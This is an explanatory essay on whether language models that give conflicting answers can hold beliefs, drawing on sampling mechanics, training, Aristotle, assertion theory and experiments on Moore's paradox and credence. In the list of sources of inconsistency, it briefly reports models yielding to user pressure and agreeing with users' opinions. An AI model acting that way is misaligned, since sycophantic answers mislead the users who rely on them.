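# Can a Language Model That Contradicts Itself Believe Anything? Contradiction, Understanding and Belief

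## How a language model comes to contradict itself, and why that seems to rule out belief

Language models are computer programs that produce text one small piece at a time. In chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, they answer factual questions fluently and often correctly, so people readily speak of what a model knows or thinks. But the same model also gives conflicting answers, and many people conclude from this that language models believe nothing. Others conclude the same because they think such a program cannot understand words at all. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether the conclusion follows in either case, and much depends on how the conflicting answers arise.

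A mild case appears in *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild* (2026), a study of the advice that chatbots give about online safety. A user asked whether a site must be safe because it uses HTTPS, the encrypted protocol behind the padlock in a browser's address bar. In one answer, Anthropic's Claude 4.7 stated that HTTPS guarantees both that the connection is encrypted and that the site is the domain it claims to be. In another, it contradicted the second claim by stating that HTTPS means only "one specific thing", encryption. Both answers scored nine or more out of ten for quality, and both gave the same sound advice, which is not to trust a site because of its padlock.

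### One question, two answers

The two HTTPS answers both open with "That's a really common misconception, and", then diverge. The explanation starts with how a model writes. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the text so far, the model computes the probability of each token in the vocabulary coming next. In an example from *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026), a model given "To be or not to" might assign the highest probability to "be". The software around the model picks one token, adds it to the text and feeds the longer text back in, repeating this until the answer is complete.

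Most chatbots choose each word at random, weighted by the probabilities, which engineers call sampling. An early choice can determine much of what follows. Once the word "two" appears in an answer about what HTTPS guarantees, a list of two items is by far the most likely continuation.

Some invented numbers show how much conflict the draw alone can produce. Suppose that a model, faced with a yes-or-no question, gives "yes" a probability of 0.7 and "no" a probability of 0.3. Someone asks the question twice, in separate conversations. The chance of "yes" and then "no" is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, and the chance of "no" and then "yes" is the same, so the chance that the two answers disagree is

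2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42.

The model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), the question and the two probabilities are the same for both answers. If the probability of "yes" is *p*, the chance that the two answers disagree is 2*p*(1 − *p*), which peaks at one half when *p* is 0.5 and drops to about 0.02 when *p* is 0.99. Asking more times makes disagreement more likely. When *p* is 0.7, the chance that ten answers all agree is under 3 per cent.

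Whoever runs the model can sharpen or flatten the probabilities before the draw with a setting called temperature. At a temperature of zero, the software always takes the most likely token. The model in the example would then answer "yes" every time, although it would still assign 0.3 to "no". How often a model contradicts itself therefore depends partly on a setting outside the model. However, Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2025) found in *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* that small models often changed their answers over ten repetitions even at low temperatures, while larger models did so much less.

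The 0.7 might be a credence, the strength with which the model believes the answer is yes. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, propose something close to this. They divide the probability of assent by the combined probability of assent and dissent, leaving out evasive replies. But the model assigns its probabilities to tokens, and a probability for the next word need not be a degree of confidence about the world. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, think it plausible that models have credences but doubt that current techniques measure them correctly. The model also behaves differently from a person who is 70 per cent sure of something, who would normally say "probably" on both occasions rather than a flat "yes" on Monday and a flat "no" on Tuesday.

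### What the model has in front of it

A model produces each answer using only its weights and its context window, which is the text that the software passes to it and usually holds the conversation so far. When someone asks about HTTPS in two separate conversations, the model produces each answer without the other in its window. Training does little to make up for this. *Position* (Pres, Li and colleagues, 2026), which argues for training models to be self-consistent, points out that developers specify and test a model's behaviour one answer at a time, so a conflict between two answers easily escapes notice.

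Within a single conversation, a model's earlier words stay in its context window, where they can help keep its later words consistent but can also trigger a reversal. No seahorse emoji has ever existed, yet in a transcript on Opper's *Is there a seahorse emoji* page, Claude Opus 4.5 answers that there is one, names the year it supposedly appeared, prints a squid, and ends by doubting that the emoji exists. heise's *ChatGPT turns off when asked for seahorse emoji* describes a similar loop in GPT-5, OpenAI's 2025 model, and plausibly explains that the model picks the token nearest to a seahorse, but no correct token exists. Once the wrong emoji is in the text, a correction becomes a likely continuation. Gemini and Meta AI answered the question correctly, so the method does not make this failure inevitable.

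Many current models write out reasoning before they answer. This reasoning is also sampled, and it goes into the context window, where it affects the final answer. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that seven runs in ten produce reasoning that makes "yes" nearly certain, and the other three produce reasoning that makes "no" nearly certain. Two runs will still disagree about 42 per cent of the time, but each answer now follows an argument and looks like a settled view. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested how far answers depend on such reasoning. They let models reason for a while, split the run into branches and questioned each branch separately. The degree of belief they inferred from the answers shifted meaningfully as the reasoning went on.

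### Where the probabilities come from

Training sets the probabilities in two stages. In the first, developers run the model over a body of text, often trillions of words long, and adjust its weights so that it gives a higher probability to the token that actually came next. This produces a base model, which can continue a text plausibly but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions.

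The people who wrote a model's training text disagree with one another, and a model that predicts them well has to give some probability to what each would write. The forum post *GPT-3, belief, and consistency*, about a model OpenAI released in 2020, describes a hypothetical case in which two equally popular versions of the poem "Jabberwocky" start alike and then diverge. At the point where they diverge, the model would probably choose between them at random.

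A subtler problem arises even when every author is consistent. Take three people with views about a bridge:

| | The bridge is old | Every old bridge is unsafe | The bridge is unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| First author | yes | yes | yes |
| Second author | yes | no | no |
| Third author | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each of the three is consistent, but the majority view in the bottom row contradicts itself. Social choice theorists call this a discursive dilemma. In *Judgment aggregation, discursive dilemma and reflective equilibrium*, Betz and Richardson suspected that language models become inconsistent in this way, and tested this by training models on artificial text from a simulated society whose members' opinions they knew. According to their summary on DebateLab@KIT's page *Can Large Language Models Rationally Revise Their Beliefs?*, the models did start out by aggregating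 the views in the texts, and the resulting dilemmas could explain the inconsistencies. The experiment shows that the mechanism works in small artificial conditions, but it is harder to say how much of a commercial chatbot's inconsistency it explains.

In the second stage, developers turn the base model into an assistant. They first train it on examples of good conversation. Then people rate its answers, a separate program learns to predict the ratings, and the developers adjust the model's weights so that it gives more answers that this program scores highly. Hofweber and colleagues stress that the ratings can reward truthfulness, which training a model to predict text does not do directly. Ratings can also reward agreeableness, and a model that learns to agree with its user will give different answers to users with different opinions.

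So sampling is only one source of conflict. Others change the text in the context window, and with it the probabilities:

- A new wording can bring a new answer, as when models in *Ethical Risks of Large Language Models in Medical Consultation* (2026) gave conflicting replies to two questions about the same legal limit on the use of one donor's sperm.
- Pressure from the user can do it: Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026), in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, got models of late 2025 to accept that Barcelona is the capital of Spain by insisting that friends must trust each other, though some newer models held out longer.
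- Where the training text conflicts, the style of a question can decide which part of it the answer follows, so that a prompt in the manner of a flat-earth rant draws a different answer from one in the manner of a school textbook.
- A change of role matters as well, and so does the company: in *SHARP* (2024), a model playing Harry Potter agrees with Hermione that monkeys can imitate and rejects the same claim when it comes from Malfoy.
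- A request to check can turn an answer round, as in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026), where Google's Gemini 2.5 produced an example with a list of its attributes and then, in the role of examiner, rejected it.

### Two arguments against belief

The case against belief comes in two forms. The first starts from contradiction.

**Argument A**

A1. The model's outputs contradict one another.
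A2. If the model had beliefs, its outputs would not contradict one another, or at least not in this way.
A3. So the model has no beliefs.

The forum post on GPT-3 compares the model to a library. A library can hold two books that contradict each other without any problem, because it only stores them. Asking what the library believes is a category mistake, and "everything" would be as good an answer as "nothing". *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* (2026) draws a related conclusion from a guessing game in which a model secretly picks a target and answers yes-or-no questions about it. The model's answers can contradict one another, or they can stay consistent while the target changes.

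Both premises are in dispute. The claim that the model's outputs contradict *one another* presupposes that they all belong to a single thing. Smolin and Wilder list several candidates: the model, an instance (the model together with the text in its context), or a character the model portrays. If each conversation is a separate candidate for belief, the two HTTPS answers are more like two people disagreeing than one person changing their answer. How much the outputs conflict is also in dispute. In the three areas Smolin and Wilder tested, a single inferred number was a good predictor of how the most capable models answered sixteen differently framed prompts.

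People have beliefs, and they contradict themselves too. Smolin and Wilder observe that humans show all the kinds of incoherence that critics hold against models, and a commenter on the GPT-3 post adds that people vehemently deny their contradictions when someone points them out. According to the post itself, however, contradictions often bother people, who then try to resolve them. This is why the premise includes the words "or not like this". The premise depends mostly on those words, so anyone who defends Argument A has to say which pattern of contradiction a believer could not show.

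Argument A might find support in a condition from the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, which *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) adopts for its tests: a model believes something if, among other things, it consistently outputs it when asked directly. As quoted there, the condition states only when a model has a belief. Argument A needs the stronger, converse claim that a model without such consistency has no belief. The evidence can also be interpreted differently. Hofweber and colleagues distinguish the irrational, who break the norms of rationality, from the arational, to which those norms do not apply. A person with contradictory beliefs is irrational, while a toaster is arational. We cannot tell from contradictory outputs alone which of the two a model resembles.

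The second argument starts from understanding, and would apply even to a model that never contradicted itself.

**Argument B**

B1. Believing what a sentence says requires understanding the sentence.
B2. The model understands nothing.
B3. So the model has no beliefs.

Levinstein and Herrmann, in *Still no Lie Detector for LLMs*, open with a popular version of the thought. One child marvels that an AI understands what water is after reading some text, and another replies that it understands only relationships between words: "None of the words connect to reality." Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, gives a more careful version based on the mechanism described above. When someone asks a model a question, he argues, the model is really given a fragment of text and the task of predicting how it might continue. On this view, a correct answer doesn't prove that the model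 understands. Hofweber and colleagues make a parallel point about knowledge. People learn about the world from a dictionary, or about wildlife from tracks in the snow, but neither the dictionary nor the snow knows anything. *The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless* goes furthest, defending the claim in its title while granting that readers can gain true beliefs from those outputs.

Many researchers reject the premise that the model understands nothing. Millière and Buckner call it a "redescription fallacy" to conclude that predicting tokens is all a model does just because it was trained to predict them. A training objective shapes a system but does not fully describe what the system can do afterwards. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, argue that models meet important conditions for having inner states that represent the world. Cappelen and Dever (2025) go further in *Going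 Whole Hog*, defending the view that ChatGPT is a complete linguistic and cognitive agent. Shanahan's description of the model sounds deflating, but in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024) he says he never meant it as a reductionist thesis. He is concerned with how people use words like "belief", which he takes to be closely tied to behaviour.

The link between belief and understanding is also open to question. It depends on how much understanding a belief requires, and Hase and colleagues (2021) warn in *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?* that many of the stricter definitions of belief rule out beliefs that real people hold. The argument is also missing a premise. A dog may believe that there is food in the bowl without understanding any sentences. To conclude that a model has no beliefs because it understands no sentences, one must also assume that it could believe only what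 sentences express.

The two arguments are harder to combine than people often suggest when they present them as strengthening each other. Argument A needs the model's outputs to contradict one another, and sentences can do that only if they mean something. Anyone who defends Argument B by claiming that the outputs are meaningless has to explain how they can also be contradictory.

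## What a contradiction is, and whether making one requires understanding

Two sentences contradict each other when they cannot both be true, whether or not anyone asserts them. Suppose someone writes "Seven is a prime number" and "Seven is not a prime number" on separate slips of paper, mixes them with a hundred others in a hat, and happens to draw those two. The sentences contradict each other, although nobody has claimed anything by drawing them. If one parrot in a pet shop squawks that the shop is open and another that it is closed, their sentences contradict each other, but neither parrot has made a mistake. Both pairs conflict because of their public meaning, which comes from the settled ways English speakers use words like "prime", "closed" and "not". That meaning doesn't depend on who or what produced the sentences.

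A speaker contradicts herself only if she asserts both sentences, that is, says them in a way that commits her to their truth. Williams and Bayne (2024) write in *Chatting with Bots* that listeners expect someone who asserts something to defend it against reasonable challenges, explain why she thinks it true, avoid flatly contradicting it a moment later, and retract it if it turns out to be unsupported. A person who says "N'djamena is the capital of Chad" to test a microphone takes on none of these duties, and neither do ants that happen to trace the same sentence in the sand.

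Inconsistent beliefs are different again, because they require a mind but no words. A woman may believe that her brother is in Lisbon until Sunday and also expect him at dinner in Leeds on Thursday, without mentioning either to anyone. Conversely, a landlord who tells one tenant that the boiler is new and another that it is twenty years old has made contradictory assertions, but his beliefs about the boiler may be consistent. So to conclude from a model's conflicting sentences that its beliefs would have to conflict, one has to assume that the model asserts those sentences and does so sincerely.

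### Conflicts that are only apparent

Some pairs of sentences only look contradictory, and others do contradict each other but don't count against the person who said them. The most common case is a change of mind. Someone may say at noon that a gate is closed, then look and say at one o'clock that it is open, without ever having believed both at the same time. Claude's reversal over the seahorse emoji might pass for a change of mind. The two HTTPS answers are harder to excuse this way, because they came from separate conversations and the model had no occasion to revise anything.

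Ambiguity can also create a false conflict. "The bank is steep" and "The bank is not steep" are both true if one is about a river and the other about a lender's fees. Words such as "I" and "now" cause a similar problem because their reference depends on who is speaking and when. Two people who say "I am hungry" and "I am not hungry" do not disagree. Suppose a chatbot writes "I have read your essay" in one conversation and "I have not read your essay" in another. Both sentences can be true if "I" refers to something that exists only within a conversation, but they may conflict if it refers to the underlying model. Counting a model's contradictions about itself therefore requires an assumption about what the speaker is.

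Someone who plays a part or quotes another person is not committed to what the words say. An actor who plays a believer on Friday and an atheist on Saturday has not contradicted himself, and neither has a historian who quotes two chronicles that disagree. The model that gave Harry Potter different answers for Hermione and Malfoy was playing a part, so its sentences conflict but show little about what the model itself would maintain.

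### What Aristotle said about belief and about meaning

The classic discussion of contradiction, in Aristotle's *Metaphysics*, separates what people say from what they believe. Aristotle defends the principle that the same attribute cannot both belong and not belong to the same subject at the same time and in the same respect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle on Non-contradiction* finds three versions of this principle in his text: one about things in the world, one about what people can believe, and one about assertion and truth.

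Aristotle gives the version about belief in Book IV (1005b), where he claims that nobody can believe the same thing to be and not to be. He argues from the principle about things, that contrary attributes cannot belong to one subject at the same time. An opinion that contradicts another is contrary to it, so a man who believed both would have contrary attributes at once, which is impossible. Some people took Heraclitus to have said that the same thing is and is not, but he is not a counterexample, because "what a man says, he does not necessarily believe".

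This reasoning supports Argument A less than it seems to. Aristotle concludes only that Heraclitus cannot have believed both halves of what he said, not that he had no beliefs. Likewise, two contradictory answers from a model would show at most that it does not believe both. It could still believe one of them, as well as other things on which its answers never conflict.

The argument also has a weak step, because two opinions can have incompatible contents without being incompatible states, just as one album can hold a photograph of a door open and another of the same door shut. The University of Vermont's *Aristotle's Principle of Non-Contradiction (PNC for short)* points out that many people do hold contradictory beliefs. It offers a reading on which Aristotle is stating a norm, that one cannot *rationally* hold both. This leaves open how often someone can violate that norm and still count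 as having beliefs.

At 1006a Aristotle considers an opponent who rejects the principle altogether. He admits that he cannot prove it directly, since any proof would assume it, but thinks he can refute the opponent if the opponent will only say something. What the opponent says must be "significant both for himself and for another", but it need not be a claim that anything is or is not the case. If he uses "man" to mean a two-footed animal, then whatever is a man must be a two-footed animal, and cannot at the same time fail to be one. So by meaning something definite he has already ruled something out. Aristotle says that an opponent who will not say anything is no better than a plant ("vegetable" in W. D. Ross's translation).

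A plant cannot contradict itself, because it says nothing. The slips in the hat are, to use Aristotle's word, significant, but only for whoever reads them. According to Argument B, a language model's words likewise mean something to the reader but nothing to the model.

### Whether the two arguments fit together

How badly this damages Argument A depends on how much meaning a defender of Argument B denies to a model's outputs. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (Hattiangadi and Schoubye, 2025) argues that words have literal meaning only when certain intentions lie behind them, and that models cannot plausibly have those intentions. If that is right, the first premise of Argument A is false as it stands, because a model's outputs only resemble English sentences that contradict one another.

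A more moderate defender of Argument B says that the outputs mean what they would mean in anyone's English, but that the model understands none of it. The outputs then do contradict one another, as the slips in the hat do. The problem is then with the second premise, which says that a believer's outputs would not conflict like this. A parrot that squawks "open" and then "closed" may well believe that there is seed in its dish. Its squawks are no evidence either way, because it does not use them to express what it believes. If a model understands nothing it writes, its contradictions are equally poor evidence about any beliefs it might have.

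A defender of Argument A can reply that it only supposes that the outputs express beliefs in order to refute the supposition, as a mathematician supposes that the square root of two is a fraction in order to show that it is not:

1. If the model's outputs expressed its beliefs, those beliefs would conflict in a certain way.
2. No believer's beliefs conflict in that way.
3. So the model's outputs do not all express its beliefs.

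This version is consistent with Argument B, since it requires only that a reader can work out what the outputs *would* express if the model meant them. Someone who is unsure which of the two arguments is sound has more reason to deny belief than either argument gives alone.

The argument then supports only the weaker conclusion that the model's outputs do not all express beliefs. The same is true of the landlord, the actor and the parrot, all of whom have beliefs. To conclude that the model has none, the defender must add that if it had any, its outputs would express them. That is a substantial claim about how what happens inside a model relates to its words, and the contradictions do not support it, though it may seem reasonable for a system that does little except produce text.

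If someone already accepts that a model understands nothing, its contradictions add nothing to the case against it having beliefs, because consistent answers would have been just as meaningless. Contradictions are evidence about belief only for someone who thinks the model might mean what it writes.

### Whether models assert anything

The same possibility is at stake in a debate about assertion. Williams and Bayne give three reasons for thinking that chatbots might assert things:

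- People go on using chatbots because their answers are informative often enough, so being informative is arguably part of what a chatbot is for.
- Chatbots seem to do different things with words, such as asking, warning and storytelling. People who complain that a model has "hallucinated" assume that it presented a falsehood as fact, and they do not complain in the same way about a short story.
- When users challenge an answer, chatbots defend it, explain it or retract it, much as people do.

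Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, argue that current models do not meet both of their requirements for assertion. An asserter's outputs must have the function of describing how things are, and those who deal with the asserter must be able to sanction it. A base model fails the first requirement. A model trained for correctness may meet it, but they argue that such a model still cannot be sanctioned.

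Butlin and Viebahn's argument depends on what a sanction is, for which Williams and Bayne set out three conditions. Listeners must keep track of the speaker's credibility, the speaker must be sensitive to this, and losing credibility must be bad for the speaker. Users can certainly track how accurate and consistent a chatbot is, and training on human ratings may make a model sensitive to such judgements. To show that meeting these two conditions is not enough, Butlin and Viebahn imagine a thermometer with a button that people press when a reading is wrong. After enough presses, it cleans and recalibrates itself. The feedback works, yet it seems implausible that the thermometer asserts anything or that the presses are a sanction, because nothing is good or bad for a thermometer. They suggest that having interests would probably require being conscious or caring about something, and they see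 little reason to attribute either to current chatbots. According to Williams and Bayne, the philosopher Reto Gubelmann also denies, in a 2024 paper, that models have interests of their own, and adds that they lack the intentions that speech acts require.

Young children are hard to classify by this standard. Asked what she did today, a toddler answers "zoo!". Williams and Bayne doubt that losing credibility is bad for her in any robust sense, and she has at best a shaky grasp of what her listener knows. Yet she is doing something close to what her older brother does when he says that they went to the zoo. Williams and Bayne propose a category of *proto-assertion* for speakers who have only some of the features of assertion, or have them only in part, and they place chatbots in it. Not everyone accepts this category. Green and Michel, whom they quote, regard asserting as all-or-nothing, like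 promising or betting. But children learn to assert gradually, and without a middle category it is hard to say what they are doing before they have fully learned.

Another objection is that asserting something requires an understanding of other minds, which models lack. On Paul Grice's classic account, a person who asserts something intends the listener to form a belief, to recognise that intention, and to form the belief partly because of that recognition. *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can’t Perform Speech Acts* (2026) argues that models cannot meet any requirement of this kind, because understanding other minds is a matter of causal knowledge and models cannot learn causal relations. The argument depends heavily on its claim about causal learning, which is as disputable as the conclusion. Grice's account may also require too much of people, since Williams and Bayne cite evidence that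 adults often rely on cruder methods in conversation.

Nobody at Anthropic had read either HTTPS answer before the user did, which makes it hard to say that the company asserted them through its chatbot. A father who sends his daughter to buy flour makes the request through her, but he knows what he wants her to say. Löhr (2025) also rejects the view that the company speaks through its chatbot, in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*. He argues that responsibility for what a chatbot says seems to belong to the chatbot itself, so we must either deny that it speaks or widen our notion of responsibility.

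If proto-assertion is the right category, a model's commitments are strongest where users can most easily check what it said before. Within a conversation, a user can point to an earlier answer, and the chatbot will usually explain or withdraw it. Ordinarily, nobody can hold it to an answer it gave a stranger in another conversation. Contradictions across conversations, such as the two about HTTPS, are therefore doubtful examples of a speaker breaking her word.

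Even if language models cannot assert anything, they might still have beliefs, since dogs assert nothing and plausibly believe a good deal. Showing that models do assert things would not be an independent argument that they have beliefs. On a common view, only something capable of belief can assert, so we would have to settle whether models can believe before deciding whether they assert.

### Moore's paradox as a test

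Even if models do not commit themselves, they might grasp what commitment involves. One way to test this is with a sentence that the philosopher G. E. Moore discussed in 1942: "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is." This sounds like a contradiction, but both halves can be true, since it often rains without a particular person believing it. It doesn't sound odd for someone else to say of the speaker, "It is raining, but she doesn't believe it," or for the speaker to say of yesterday, "It was raining, but I didn't believe it." The usual explanation is that by asserting "It is raining" the speaker represents herself as believing it, and she then denies that she does. The conflict is between what she says and what she does in saying it. It disappears if she is only reading the first half from a worksheet, because she is then not asserting it.

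Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, ran the first test of the paradox on language models. They used 12 models: eleven with published weights, from the Qwen3.5, K2-Horizon and Gemma 4 families, and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5. From each of 200 propositions, such as "The side gate is closed", they built three sentences:

- a coherent one ("The side gate is closed, but that's okay");
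- a Moorean one ("The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that");
- a contradiction ("The side gate is closed, but it isn't").

They told each model that someone called Robin had sincerely said the sentence, and asked whether it made sense. Overall, the models accepted the coherent sentences most often, the Moorean ones less often and the contradictions least, the same order in which people rank them. The one exception was Haiku when it reasoned before answering.

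A model might have memorised that sentences ending "but I don't believe that" are odd. Rewording the Moorean sentences, or inserting material between their halves, did not make any family of models accept them more often. The researchers then kept the words but had the speaker read the first half aloud instead of asserting it. In the new story, a teacher asks pupils to read a sentence aloud from a worksheet and add their own comment, and Robin's worksheet has "The side gate is closed" on it. As a control, Robin also says "It's my turn, but I don't believe that", whose first half is not on the worksheet. The table gives the average change in acceptance, in percentage points, from asserting to reading.

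| Robin's sentence | Model reasons first | Model answers at once |
|---|---|---|
| Moorean, first half read aloud | +53 | +40 |
| Coherent | +6 | +15 |
| Moorean, first half not read aloud | −4 | +10 |

The classroom setting had little effect on how the models judged the other sentences, so the models were mostly responding to the fact that Robin was reading. This is good evidence that their judgements depend on the kind of speech act as well as the wording.

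Zheng and colleagues then asked whether the models reach these judgements by reasoning about the speaker. They relied on a standard model of conversation, the Rational Speech Act framework, in which a listener works out a speaker's situation *s* from her utterance *u*:

*L*(*s* | *u*) ∝ *P*(*s*) × *S*(*u* | *s*)

Here *P*(*s*) is how likely the situation *s* was beforehand, and *S*(*u* | *s*) is how likely a speaker in that situation is to say *u*. The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". If a speaker in some situation would never say *u*, *S* is zero, so the product is zero however likely the situation was beforehand. A listener who reasons this way must rule that situation out.

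The researchers described twelve situations, which differed in the facts, Robin's evidence, her beliefs and what she was doing. In one, she has evidence that a skywalk is safe but cannot bring herself to believe it. In others, she is teasing a friend or reading notes aloud. Each model rated how likely Robin was to say each of four sentences in each situation. Separately, it rated how likely each situation was, given that she had said each sentence.

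The models' ratings as speakers often did not match their ratings as listeners. As speakers, most models had Robin assert what she believed even against her evidence, so on the skywalk she would say that it was not safe. Most of them ruled out the Moorean sentence there. But as listeners, many of the same models accepted the skywalk as a situation in which she might have said that sentence. Averaged by family, models that answered without reasoning first accepted between 2 and 34 per cent of the situations that they should have excluded by their own ratings. When they reasoned first, they accepted between 27 and 58 per cent.

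Those percentages depend partly on a cut-off, because the researchers counted a low enough speaker rating as "never". When Qwen3.5-9B reasoned first, it gave the Moorean sentence a probability of 4 per cent as a speaker in the skywalk situation, which counted as never. As a listener, it gave that situation a probability of 17 per cent. But its speaker ratings for the sentence were low in all twelve situations, and if those situations are equally likely to begin with, the formula turns the 4 per cent into about 15, close to its listener rating. Other mismatches remain after this correction. Qwen3.5-27B gave the sentence a probability of zero in a situation where Robin's evidence conflicts and she leans towards disbelief, but as a listener it gave that situation 10 per cent.

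The models' written reasoning suggests that they use another method. When the sentence came without a story, the models rejected it by applying a rule in 70 per cent of the reasoning texts, either naming Moore's paradox or stating that sincere assertion implies belief. They never reasoned from Robin's evidence and beliefs to what she could properly assert. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models have learned the paradox as a fact about sentences rather than as a requirement on speakers. They also warn that written reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer.

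That conclusion seems slightly too strong. The rule that the models recalled, that sincere assertion implies belief, is a requirement on speakers, and a student who learned it from a textbook would learn something true about assertion. But many of the models don't apply it consistently when they switch from predicting Robin's words to interpreting them. It is also unclear whether people would do better, because only the models took the speaker and listener tests. All but one of the models were fairly small, with at most 36 billion weights, and larger ones may behave differently.

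The speaker in these tests was always Robin. The models predicted what she would say and made no claims of their own about the gate. A model could fully understand what an assertion commits Robin to without its own assertions committing it to anything, just as a spectator can know the rules of chess without playing.

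## What it takes to have a belief, and whether fluent text is enough

In March 2025 Eric Schwitzgebel asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then a recent model, which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table. It answered iron. It then reasoned that manganese is number 25, so the element must be number 27, and called that iron too. Finally it listed manganese, iron and cobalt as numbers 25, 26 and 27 and correctly concluded that the answer was cobalt. Schwitzgebel reports in *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots “Believe”* that the model sometimes answered the same question rightly or wrongly without contradicting itself.

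It is hard to say whether the model believed the element was cobalt, believed it was iron, or believed neither. Believing a proposition means taking it to be true, but philosophers disagree about what that amounts to. Their accounts fall into four main families, with quite different implications for Claude's muddled answer.

### An inner state that does the work of belief

According to representationalism, someone who believes that cobalt is two places to the right of manganese on the periodic table has an inner state that represents this and functions as a belief. A chemist can combine it with her other beliefs to reach new conclusions, and with her desires to decide what to do. The state's function matters as well as its content, because a hope or fear can have the same content as a belief.

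On this account, Claude's words are only evidence of what happened inside it, and they fit several possibilities. The model may have had a state that encoded cobalt's correct position but didn't influence the first sentence. It may have had two conflicting states, one that produced the first sentence and one that produced the last. Or it may have had no state about cobalt's position until it wrote out the list and read the answer off it, much as a person might count along the table with a finger.

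To find out which, researchers have to examine the model's internal activity. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose conditions that an inner state should meet to count as belief-like. It should be accurate on subjects the model could be expected to know about, coherent with the model's other such states, and uniform, so that the model represents truth the same way in chemistry as in football. The model should also use it to produce its answers. On this view, contradictions between inner states can count against belief, and conflicting sentences are only an indirect sign of those contradictions.

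### A pattern of tendencies

Dispositionalists think that to have a belief is to have certain tendencies. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) quotes Robert Stalnaker's version, in which to believe something is to tend to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if it and one's other beliefs were true. If Anna wants bread and believes that the bakery shuts at five, she will tend to set out before five. This definition fits language agents, programs that use a language model to plan and carry out tasks, better than it fits chatbots that only answer questions, because it is unclear what such a chatbot wants.

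In *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, Schwitzgebel (2000) treats belief as a set of tendencies to think and feel as well as to act. Someone who believes that there is beer in the fridge will say so if asked, will infer that there is beer in the kitchen, and will be surprised to find the fridge empty. He compares beliefs to personality traits. An extravert's brain makes her outgoing, but being an extravert is simply being outgoing in many situations, so a creature with a very different brain and the same tendencies would be just as extraverted. He defends this account on the practical ground that people want to know what their friends believe because they care what those friends will do, feel and conclude.

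Tendencies can also be mixed. In *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, Schwitzgebel (2008) discusses a person who sincerely says that all races are equally intelligent but often acts and reacts as if they were not. He thinks there is no yes-or-no answer to whether this person believes what they say, because they are in an in-between state.

Claude's tendencies about cobalt were similarly mixed, and Schwitzgebel doubts that models like it had even a loose kind of belief on the matter. Under dispositionalism, answering consistently is part of having a belief, so a model that answers inconsistently lacks part of what it takes to have one. Contradictory answers therefore count more heavily against belief than they do under representationalism. This makes dispositionalism the most promising basis for Argument A, which concludes from contradictions that a model has no beliefs.

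But it supports that conclusion only for one proposition at a time. Someone who keeps changing her mind about whether her cousin's wedding is on the 12th or the 19th may have no belief about the date, but she still believes that her cousin is getting married. Schwitzgebel finds that models are very stable on common knowledge, such as Paris being the capital of France, and draw sensible inferences from it. To conclude from mixed tendencies about cobalt that a model has no beliefs at all, a defender of Argument A would have to show that the model is just as unstable on everything else it talks about.

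### Attribution that predicts behaviour

Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman give an interpretationist definition, which Smolin and Wilder adopt for their experiments: a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if the hypothesis that it is rational and has them predicts its actions well enough. The approach owes much to Daniel Dennett. *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?* cites his claim that even thermostats have beliefs.

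An interpretationist would judge Claude by more than one sentence. The hypothesis that Claude believes the answer is cobalt predicts the end of its reply but not the beginning. A broader hypothesis, that Claude believes manganese, iron and cobalt are elements 25, 26 and 27 and wants to answer correctly, might predict most of what it writes about them. A lapse is then evidence against the attribution but does not refute it. It is unclear how many lapses would refute it, because the definition's "well enough" has no obvious threshold.

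Smolin and Wilder turned this idea into a test. They gave models 500 cases in each of three areas: patients who might have chronic kidney disease, games of Werewolf in which one player is secretly the werewolf, and social science experiments whose results the model had to predict. They asked sixteen questions about each case. Three were about how likely something was, and thirteen required a decision, such as whether to test the patient.

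Many of the decisions were the same problem in different words. Suppose a model gives a patient a 40 per cent chance of having the disease. If told to test whenever the chance is above a third, it should test. It should also test if told that missing a case is twice as bad as a false alarm, because the expected loss is 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 from not testing and 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 from testing. It should accept a bet that wins two points if the patient has the disease and loses one if not, since the expected gain is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. At 30 per cent, it should not test under either instruction and should refuse the bet.

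Smolin and Wilder then supposed that a single number *z* between 0 and 1, the model's degree of belief, lies behind all sixteen answers to a case. The probability *P* of a yes to decision question *j* depends on it as follows:

log(*P* / (1 − *P*)) = *a*ⱼ + *b*ⱼ × log(*z* / (1 − *z*))

Here *a*ⱼ sets how readily the model says yes to that question, and *b*ⱼ sets how sharply its answer depends on *z*. Because *b*ⱼ must be positive, a higher degree of belief always makes a yes more likely. Without some such restriction, one number could encode any pattern of answers, and a good fit would be uninformative.

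The researchers inferred *z* from some of a model's answers and used it to predict the others. For highly capable models, the predictions ranked pairs of cases correctly 80 to 95 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. For the strongest models, the method also worked on kinds of instruction and whole areas it had not been fitted to. Weaker models were much less predictable, and they often needed higher confidence to accept a bet than to act on an equivalent instruction.

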